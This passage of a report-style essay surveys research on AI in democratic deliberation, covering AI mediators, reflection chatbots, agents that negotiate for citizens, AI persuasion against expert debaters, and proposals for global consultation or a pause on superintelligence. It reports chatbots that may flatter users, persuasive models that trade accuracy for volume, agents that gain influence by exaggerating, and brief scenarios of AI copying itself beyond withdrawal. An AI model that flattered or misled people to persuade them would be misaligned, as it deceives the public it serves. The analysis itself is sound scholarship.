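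The AI mediator aimed for agreement but still took account of dissenters. In divided groups, minorities made up 29% of members on average. By Tessler and colleagues' measure, minority opinions had 29% of the influence on the mediator's first statements and 36% on the revised ones. Even so, members moved towards the majority's side more often than away from it.

The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who resembled the UK population. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The participants heard no experts and received no evidence about crime or migration, and the machine does not check facts. There is therefore little reason to think their new opinions were better informed, though they may have been more considered.

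### The limits its designers see

Some of the same researchers reassessed the idea in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They think the main promise is scale, because a language model could read thousands of opinions, which no human mediator could do. But they had tested only small groups, in which a person can mediate nearly as well. In a large and varied population, a system that seeks the widest agreement might produce bland statements with little content. It would also be hard to check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions included some that nobody had expressed.

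Their suggested remedy is to work in stages. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, each with its own statement. The machine would then look for common ground among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting statements. People could check their own table's statement, which makes the process easier to trust. However, views can be lost at each stage. If one person at every table raised the same worry, 100 people would share it, yet it might get half a sentence in each table's statement and be left out at the next stage.

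If the second model misreads people who write in non-standard English, its predicted rankings in effect miscount their votes. Participants might also exaggerate their views to pull the statement towards them, and they have more reason to do so when a real policy depends on the result. Nobody has tested the machine under those conditions. Because participants never speak to one another, they also have little chance to build the trust they may need to carry out a decision together.

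Tessler and colleagues treat the machine's statements as proposals that people can reject, not as binding policies. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) take a similar view in *Position*, a paper for a machine-learning conference. They want AI to prompt reflection, summarise contributions and keep discussion civil, all of which it can do cheaply for very large groups, but they would keep it separate from formal decisions.

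### Coaching people before they talk

AI can also prepare people for a discussion that they then hold themselves. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version, an assistant that suggested rewordings to one person in a divisive online conversation. That person could use or ignore them. The other person then rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but neither changed their position on the policy.

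*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) reported a trial with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. The topics were police use of live facial recognition, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and ending federal funding for public broadcasting. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing without AI, and a third set watched an unrelated video.

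The researchers scored each discussion on a standard index that measures how much participants give reasons, respect opponents' arguments and look for consensus. Groups that talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that watched the video, and 0.27 higher than those that reflected alone. About 62% of the chatbot groups did better than the typical video group, compared with the 50% expected if the chatbot made no difference. All the benefit came from groups whose members disagreed at the start. Reflecting alone did not raise the scores, and it made people's positions slightly more extreme than watching the video did, perhaps because people mostly rehearse their own side when they think alone.

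The result may be biased because the same Google model, Gemma, ran the reflective chats and graded the discussions. It may have given higher grades to a style of argument it had encouraged. Li and colleagues had people check 108 messages, and their checks supported the grades, which reduces the concern but doesn't eliminate it.

The chatbot had no effect on how far people's opinions moved overall. On a seven-point scale, opinions shifted by 0.73 points with the chatbot and 0.79 with the video. People who used the chatbot did more of their rethinking before the discussion and less during it. This is reassuring for anyone who fears that such tools steer opinion, but it also means that the discussions improved without persuading people any more or less on average.

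### Agents that deliberate for people

Even with an AI mediator, people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026), which describes a system of AI representatives, argues that human attention is therefore the limit on scale. A representative could take part in a hundred discussions that the person it represents has no time for.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, November 2026) tested three ways of using AI to gather public input on AI policy, and each of the 746 American participants tried all three. Each task was to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. In the privacy task, for example, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data. In one process, the participant argued directly with four AI agents that played other citizens. In another,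 an agent interviewed the participant and then argued on their behalf. In the third, a single model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone.

Participants gave direct discussion an average of 7.6 out of 10 for satisfaction, the agents 6.9 and the single model 6.1. They rated the agents about as fair as direct discussion. But no process included a second person, so the study doesn't show how the agents compare with a citizens' panel. When the researchers asked participants to imagine a discussion with other people, half preferred that and half preferred the agents.

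How people instruct their agents could matter a great deal. Anthis and colleagues studied this in 5,947 further deliberations in which AI models also played the citizens. They scored each agent by how closely the final budget matched what its citizen wanted. If a citizen wanted a 40–30–20–10 split and the group settled on 25% for each priority, the differences would add up to 40 points. The score would be 100 minus half that total, or 80.

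Agents did better when instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their demands in numbers. Exaggerated numbers also helped, though less than honest ones, as did speaking later in the discussion. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least. Whether an agent relied on logical argument or personal stories made no detectable difference.

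These are bad signs for a process that should respond to reasons, because length and stubbornness have nothing to do with the merits of a case. A person gains by telling their agent to give no ground, but if everyone does so, the advantage largely cancels out and deliberation becomes haggling. Participants whose agents happened to be less cooperative were happier with being represented. One participant whose agent was too polite complained that it had been "steamrolled".

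Agents can also be too agreeable. In an earlier version of the experiment, they drafted rules in ordinary language for governing swarms of AI agents, and all 1,000 deliberations ended at the first opportunity because the agents already agreed. The researchers switched to budgets to force a conflict. A government that used such agents to write a general statement on superintelligence might therefore get unanimous support for wording that settled nothing.

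### Chatbots compared with deliberative polls

Most people who discuss politics with AI use an ordinary chatbot, not a specially designed mediator. Hewitt and colleagues proposed using deliberative polls as a standard for judging whether a chatbot's influence is healthy. In their March 2026 study of 65 proposals and six models from different companies, chatbots tended to move opinion in the same direction as deliberative polls had. A control group that chatted about travel showed no such pattern, so the content of the conversation was responsible.

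About 44% of participants said the conversation had changed their views. The six models influenced participants about equally, although participants found some of them far more accurate and enjoyable than others. Unlike in the polls, opinions became slightly more spread out after the chats, but the increase was not clearly larger than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suspect flattery, because a chatbot may tell users what they want to hear and a political opponent seldom does.

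The comparison is only as reliable as the poll it uses as a standard. If the briefing materials slanted the poll's results, a chatbot that matched those results would share the slant, and one that moved people the other way might be giving them better information. The comparison also applies only to models that nobody has instructed to take a side.

### AI against champion debaters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (first published in June 2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues studied models that did have such instructions. Their four experiments comprised 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or a machine. The table shows how far each kind of human persuader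 moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | About three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues, after typically 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
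| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Choice of issues and about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The best persuaders in every group except the first could win up to £1,000, but no individual's estimated effect matched the AI's average. The fourth experiment tested action instead of opinion. Participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

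The AI won mainly by saying more. Debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups of persuaders, human and AI, those who made more claims changed more minds. It is unclear whether every extra claim helps or whether a longer list is just more likely to include one that suits the listener.

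### Persuasion and accuracy

In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, the total number of claims the AI made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. The share of false claims participants heard was almost unrelated to whether they thought the AI had made things up, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, assigned different persuasion prompts at random, so it gives better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between debaters and canvassers. Prompts that led models to make more factual claims made them more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasion also tended to reduce accuracy. Some models in the 2026 experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders, so inaccuracy is not inevitable. But a campaign that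 trains a model only to persuade will have little reason to correct the model's errors if listeners don't notice them.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign would therefore want to reach people just before they vote. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI. Suppose a ban on superintelligence is set to lose by 51% to 49%, and its supporters get one opponent in twenty to talk to the AI the day before the vote. If 48% of those opponents switched, the ban would pass with 50.2%.

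That calculation rests on assumptions that favor the campaign. The participants were paid volunteers, but real voters can leave the conversation, so reaching people may be harder than persuading them. Many voters would also hear from the other side, which nobody in these conversations did. The human persuaders were also strangers to the participants, and a friend or a doctor might have done better.

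AI companies would have the least trouble reaching voters, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if every campaign could use the best models, the suppliers could gain power because they decide which positions a model will argue for. Unlike most political issues, AI regulation directly affects the suppliers' own interests. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities and local activists compete with richer opponents. The suppliers' power over AI policy worries me less than it might if voters had no other sources, but it would give the industry a more effective tool than the advertisements it bought in the 2026 elections.

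### Better discussion and better decisions

These experiments measured which statements people preferred, how far they agreed, how well they argued, how satisfied they were and how much their opinions changed. None tested whether a group reached a more accurate conclusion. A group can easily do well on these measures and still be wrong. For example, a mediator could bring five people to agree that current safety tests are adequate when the tests are inadequate. Two sides can also exchange reasons courteously while relying on a false figure that both accept.

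Researchers could test directly whether an AI mediator makes groups more accurate. They could ask groups with and without one to answer factual questions whose answers only the researchers know, or to make forecasts that can be checked within a few months. Questions of value have no answer key, but researchers could check whether a group's conclusions are consistent and whether its members still endorse them a year later.

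AI may also harm collective judgment even if it helps each individual. Condorcet's theorem depends on voters making different mistakes, but if one model briefed, coached and mediated for a whole country, everyone would share its errors. Switching between companies might not help much, because the six models in Hewitt and colleagues' study moved opinion similarly. The risk would be especially high if the public relied on AI to assess AI's dangers, because a flaw common to all the models could hide the evidence people needed.

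### Whether the tools take the politics out of disagreement

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several arguments from critics who think better mediation would not address the real problem. Volpe objects that Habermas never wanted discussion organised around reaching consensus, and that designing a machine to maximise consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views by talking to one another. Palomo Hernández argues that choices about training data, goals and vote-counting build in a particular idea of what deliberation is for. Palomo Hernández and Oleart also argue that treating disagreement as a technical problem depoliticises it and cuts out the organisations that normally stand between citizens and the state.

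A warehouse worker who expects to lose her job to automation and a shareholder who expects to profit from it may both endorse a statement that AI should benefit everyone. Their interests still conflict, and the worker might gain more from a union than from the shared statement. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments never met as members of a union or a party, and an AI model generated the questions they discussed.

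The designers partly answer this objection by saying that common ground can include a clear account of disagreements, which people can then settle by voting or bargaining. A union could use the same tool to find out what its members want before it negotiates. But this would require a system that rewards honest descriptions of conflict, whereas the Habermas Machine rewards statements that people endorse. The objection is therefore a good one against using such a machine to make decisions, but weaker against using it to prepare for decisions people make through ordinary politics.

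### Whether governments could run them

In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Weinberg (2026) argues that public bodies are not ready to use these tools well. Most lack the technical staff to choose a system or check its output, so they depend on private vendors. They often waive or fail to exercise their rights to audit the software. Electoral technology has international monitoring norms, but no comparable standard exists for AI that summarises what citizens say.

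Some governments already use AI in public consultations. Fort Collins, Colorado, used it to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed land-use plan, and California has used it in a consultation on rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. One problem Weinberg lists is that automated summaries tend to lose uncommon views. If 200 of 10,000 comments on a transport plan concern one immigrant neighbourhood, software may file them under "community impact" or drop them, and neither the residents nor the officials would know.

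If a ministry with the same weaknesses consulted the public about superintelligence, it would have to trust an AI company's product to report fairly what people think of AI companies. Weinberg wants independent tests of whether a system preserves minority views as well as human readers do, and would bar systems that fail. Participants should also be able to see how the software classified their comments and correct any mistakes. Some checks need little expertise. If officials read a random sample of 300 of the 10,000 comments, they could expect to find about six on the immigrant neighbourhood, and the chance of finding none would be well under 1%.

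## Plans for a worldwide consultation and for postponing irreversible choices

There are two main responses to the charge that public discussion is not a plan. One is Hélène Landemore's proposal to have AI question hundreds of millions of people about AI itself. Fort Collins used AI on a much smaller scale, to read about 4,000 responses on land use. The other response is to postpone irreversible choices until people are better able to make them.

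### Landemore's three tiers

Landemore would hold assemblies and referendums in as many countries as possible if there were a few years to spare. She fears there may not be enough time, so she would start with the fastest method and use slower ones to correct its results.

| Tier | What happens | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot consultation | AI platforms ask their users what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it, and models turn the answers into a short draft within months | A first statement, in case there is no time for anything else |
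| Online deliberation | People discuss the issues with one another in real time, helped by AI facilitators | Human reasons, which check and correct those the models supplied |
| Assemblies | Local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, report to a global assembly that can ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts | More varied participants, official standing and a record independent of the companies |

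Landemore's proposal is far more specific than OpenAI's 2023 call for "public consultation", because she addresses the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta by name and tells each what to do next. But it is a plan for finding out what people want, and somebody else would have to act on the answer. A regulator who read a draft saying that AI must never escape human control would still not know which training run to stop.

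### Whether it could be fast enough

Asking the questions would be fairly easy, since Anthropic's AI interviewer reached nearly 81,000 people in a week. Public bodies have consulted fewer people. Vietnam Investment Review's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026) mentions a Finnish consultation with more than 18,000 participants.

National and global assemblies might need three years, much longer than a six-month consultation. If AI kept improving at the rates METR measured, the length of tasks it can complete would grow two- or threefold in six months and between 35- and 512-fold in three years. Members of the final assembly would be judging very different systems from those the first respondents had used. Broad principles would remain applicable longer than detailed rules.

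The early draft could also become hard to replace, because companies might train models on it before any assembly had met. Landemore expects the slower tiers to take over before the draft becomes hard to replace, but her scheme doesn't guarantee this. An expiry date would help, such as having the draft lapse after two years unless an assembly renewed it.

### Who would be missing

About 2.2 billion people are offline, and the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) notes that this affects women disproportionately. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI do not officially operate in mainland China, which has about 1.1 billion internet users. Together these groups are roughly two-fifths of humanity. Landemore invites Chinese technology companies to join. Their participation would narrow the gap, but their users might not feel free to criticise the government's plans.

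People who avoid chatbots may think differently about AI. Suppose a third of humanity uses chatbots, and 40% of users want strict limits on AI, compared with 70% of everyone else. Overall, 60% of people want strict limits, but a consultation of users would show 40%, whether it reached a million people or a billion. A random sample of 1,000 people would usually come within three points of the true figure. Landemore suggests breaking the results down by region, but each region's results would still leave out the people who don't use chatbots.

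Assemblies chosen by lot would represent people better, at least in free countries. The Carnegie Endowment's *AI and Democracy* (2026) counts 88 democracies and 91 autocracies. In many of the autocracies, assembly members could not safely say that their government should have less control over AI.

Landemore points out that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected this without discarding the constitutions. But American women waited more than 130 years for a constitutional right to vote. The comparison is reassuring only if people can still correct their mistakes after superintelligence arrives.

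### How models would summarise the answers

The models that wrote the draft would have their own biases. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with surveys of people in 88 countries. The models often held more extreme values than the average person, and some were more secular or more individualist than any society on Earth. Such a model might give a widespread religious objection half a sentence and a concern about privacy a whole paragraph. Landemore suggests having several models debate the draft. The debate would leave a record of their disagreements but would not expose biases they all share.

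Even an unbiased model needs a rule for deciding which statements represent the public, and different rules can select different statements. Anthropic's 2023 experiment multiplied the levels of support in two groups. That method would rank a bland statement that 70% of each group accept (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) above one that 95% of a large group and 50% of a small group accept (0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475), even though more people accept the second statement.

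In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue that no collective will exists independently of the procedure used to find it. They would use AI summaries to help a society see possible directions, but they warn against making the summaries binding. Landemore's chatbot draft fits this advice as long as no one treats it as binding.

### Who would control the process, and what force it would have

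The companies would be asking the public how they themselves should be governed. Landemore wants the United Nations to convene the final global assembly, so that the companies do not end up owning a process they started. By then, however, they might have chosen the questions, run the interviews and supplied the models that summarised the answers. An independent body could write the questions and release the answers without names, so that outsiders could check the summary with other software. It could also ask whether companies should stop building more powerful models, a question they have avoided in their own consultations.

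Landemore expects the resulting "global constitution" to have the same kind of force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but campaigners would cite it and governments would lose respect by ignoring it. The UN adopted the Declaration in 1948, and the two treaties that turned most of it into law took effect in 1976. A similar wait would be too long if superintelligence is only a few years away.

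She adds that countries refusing to take part could lose access to joint safety research, computing power and chips. That threat would work best against countries with little AI of their own. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from a UN scientific panel showing that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. If both refused, all other countries together would have about a tenth of that power to withhold. The Netherlands has some leverage because it makes machines that advanced chip factories need, but using that leverage would risk a dispute with far stronger countries over a document with no legal force.

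### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN already has an official forum for discussing AI, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Under the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the forum meets for up to two days a year and excludes military AI, and its two co-chairs write a summary. The same resolution created the scientific panel, whose 40 members assess the evidence but may not prescribe policy.

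The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts over 60 ministers. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank building national capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. People who write to the UN are not a random sample of the public, but this difference is a reason not to assume governments share their citizens' priorities.

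Geneva produced no binding commitments. The co-chairs' 18-page summary appeared two months later, and the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists its four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI holds great promise, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks.
- Large gaps in computing power, data and skills affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
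- AI must respect human rights, and children in particular need protection from it.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Few governments would object to any of these, and none settles whether anyone should build superintelligence. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found that states did not even share a commitment to human rights as the basis for governing AI. The European Union and Australia stressed human rights, but the joint statement of the Group of 77 developing countries and China did not mention them.

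The United States, which has the most advanced AI, also kept its distance, sending a White House adviser who emphasised adoption and economic growth. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, criticise the US's marginal role and note that the Dialogue has no legal authority to turn talk into enforceable commitments. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) notes the deeper difficulty that including every country gives the forum legitimacy but makes agreement harder.

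At the next session, in New York in May 2027, the co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, will have the more ambitious task of getting governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes that governments still disagree about the scope of AI governance and which institutions should carry it out. The Dialogue has no mandate to meet after the New York session unless the General Assembly renews it.

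### The campaign for a Citizens' Track

Ordinary citizens have no formal place in the Dialogue. Chagas (2026), in *After Geneva, AI Governance Must Confront the Trust Deficit*, observes that it reaches organisations able to take part in international meetings but does not naturally reach Brazil's quilombola communities, which were founded by people who escaped slavery. Some people in these communities associate AI with surveillance.

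A coalition called the Citizens' Track on AI wants to change this and launched its campaign in Geneva during the Dialogue. Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* asks leaders to create "docking points", where official bodies would hear and respond to the results of public deliberation around the world. Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* describes formats ranging from short community conversations to formal citizens' assemblies. An earlier Connected by Data report, summarised by The Living Library, also proposed letting citizens review scientific reports on AI.

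That last idea would suit the UN well. Its scientific panel is allowed to describe a risk but not to say whether the risk is acceptable, and a global panel of citizens could give its view on whether it is before each Dialogue. The *Global Assembly Evaluation Report* describes a global citizens' assembly on the climate crisis that has already met, so such a panel is feasible. But none of the four areas of convergence from Geneva mentions citizens' assemblies, and even if the campaign succeeds, citizens would be advising a forum that cannot make rules.

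### Viatopia and the long reflection

The second answer requires less of public discussion for now. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have promoted a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what kind of future would be best. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill introduced the broader idea of a viatopia, an intermediate state of society that is on track for a nearly ideal future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. The long reflection is one possible viatopia.

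MacAskill proposes that society pursue things that would be useful whatever people eventually choose, such as scientific knowledge, material abundance, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He also wants society to keep many futures possible and help people reflect on their values. He compares humanity to lost adventurers who climb to higher ground before choosing a route. He rejects designing a perfect society now, because past utopias look appalling to later generations.

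He contrasts this with what Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering, in which a society fixes its most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks that superintelligence will bring too many large problems at once and that people will need a way to rank them. His example is whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. But his own list includes both abundance and low risk, so it does not settle that choice either.

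A society can end a pause but cannot reverse extinction, which seems to favour delay if the aim is to keep options open. Delay also does permanent harm. About 60 million people die each year, and if advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean six million more deaths. The superforecasters' median estimate of a 0.38% risk of extinction amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, so removing that risk entirely would justify a delay of up to five years. The AI specialists' estimate of 3% would justify up to 40 years. A delay that did nothing to make AI safer would not be justified. These figures count only people alive now, so anyone who also cares about the many generations that extinction would prevent should accept a much longer delay.

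### Separating deliberation from competition

Rival countries or companies might never agree to wait. In 2021 the AI-safety researcher Paul Christiano suggested a way for them to keep competing without the competition determining their values. Suppose two countries disagree about what the future should look like. Each could have a trustworthy AI system earn money and defend its territory while its citizens took years to work out what they wanted. The citizens would then tell the AI how to use the wealth and influence it had gained. Their conclusions would depend much less on which ideas had helped them win.

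Christiano saw several weaknesses in the idea. It works only if the AI systems are loyal and capable enough to protect people, so it cannot help with the decision to build the first such systems. People also need to talk to one another to deliberate, and the same conversations can be used to manipulate them. Finally, rivals may take too long to reach a fair agreement. While neither knows which of them will end up stronger, both have a reason to agree to treat the loser well. If they talk slowly while their AI systems compete quickly, the winner may become obvious before they agree, and would then have little reason to offer fair terms. They would therefore need to agree early on how to share power, even if they left questions about values for later.

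Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, raised the more basic objection that people may have reasoned as well as they have only because competition forced them to. In his view, the habits of the European Enlightenment spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or catch up economically. Without that pressure, standards of reasoning might drift as fashions in clothing do, with nothing to correct them.

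Bryan Caplan's theory of rational irrationality supports this worry. If an AI kept people safe and rich whatever they believed, they would lose even less by holding a false belief than voters do.

Christiano accepted that competition is a useful check on bad ideas, but doubted that societies without it would decline permanently. Dai admitted he had no direct evidence that they would. Dai thought humanity would probably lose more than half of its future's potential value through poor deliberation, while Christiano estimated the loss at about a fifth. Christiano also suggested keeping safer kinds of competition, such as countries competing to be good places to live. This suggestion seems the best reply to Dai, because a country that adopted foolish ideas would lose residents without anyone having to conquer it.

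### Who would enforce a delay

A delay works only if nobody with the means to build superintelligence breaks it. One very powerful country might be able to stop all the others, but it could then impose its own choice about the future, which a period of reflection is supposed to prevent. Trustworthy AI systems might police an agreement, but people would first have to learn how to build them.

The remaining option is an agreement between the leading powers. This is made easier by the fact that the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power the UN panel measured. Each would still need to inspect the other's data centres and trust the results. The agreement would also have to last. If it had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60% chance of surviving ten years but only an 8% chance of surviving fifty. A period of reflection lasting generations would need a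 far more stable political order than any that exists today.

Critics can fairly object that this reasoning is circular, since societies that cannot make competent decisions about AI may not manage to pause it either. But a pause requires much less agreement than a permanent settlement. People who want different futures can all prefer not to have a rival's future forced on them, and people who disagree about extinction risk can agree to wait for particular test results. Most Americans already want AI to slow down, though they agree on little else about it.

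The harder decision would be when to end the pause. Somebody would have to judge that people had reflected enough, or that AI was now safe, and those who expected to profit from ending the pause would press for an early answer. A pause might improve collective judgment on that question and could postpone the need for it, but would not remove that need.

### Keeping power dispersed and errors correctable

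Pluralists think both plans expect too much agreement. Popper held that the central political question is how to organise institutions so that bad rulers cannot do too much damage, rather than who should rule. By that standard, humanity needs many governments, companies and civic groups that can check one another, try different policies and abandon those that fail, rather than a global constitution or a long reflection.

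Revising rules with experience has worked for other technologies. The NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA as evidence of safety accumulated, and Cambridge revised its ordinance after several years of using it. Different American states can now test different AI laws. Voters don't have to be especially wise beforehand for this to work, so pluralism is the least demanding answer to critics who think voters know too little.

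To correct a mistake, people must notice it and have the power to stop it before the damage becomes permanent. With advanced AI, they might not have time. Tanner and colleagues report the UN scientific panel's warning that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it. Human extinction would leave nobody to learn from the mistake. A system that has copied itself around the world may be impossible to withdraw, and a government that uses AI to make itself impossible to remove has ended the process that was supposed to correct it.

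Dispersed power can even make such a mistake more likely. If ten developers each had an independent 2% chance of causing an irreversible accident in a given year, the chance of at least one accident that year would be about 18%. Putting one organisation in charge might lower that chance, but it would raise the risk that the organisation took permanent control.

A pluralist could respond by giving several bodies the power to stop a project instead of the power to start one. Suppose three independent bodies had to approve any system that might be impossible to withdraw, and each detected 70% of dangerous ones. Only 2.7% of dangerous systems would get past all three. But if each body also wrongly blocked 10% of safe systems, about 27% of safe systems would fail to win approval from all three. This rule may be reasonable for the few decisions that nobody can reverse, but it would be a bad one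 for ordinary software. Both figures assume that the bodies' errors are independent, so the bodies would need different sources of evidence.
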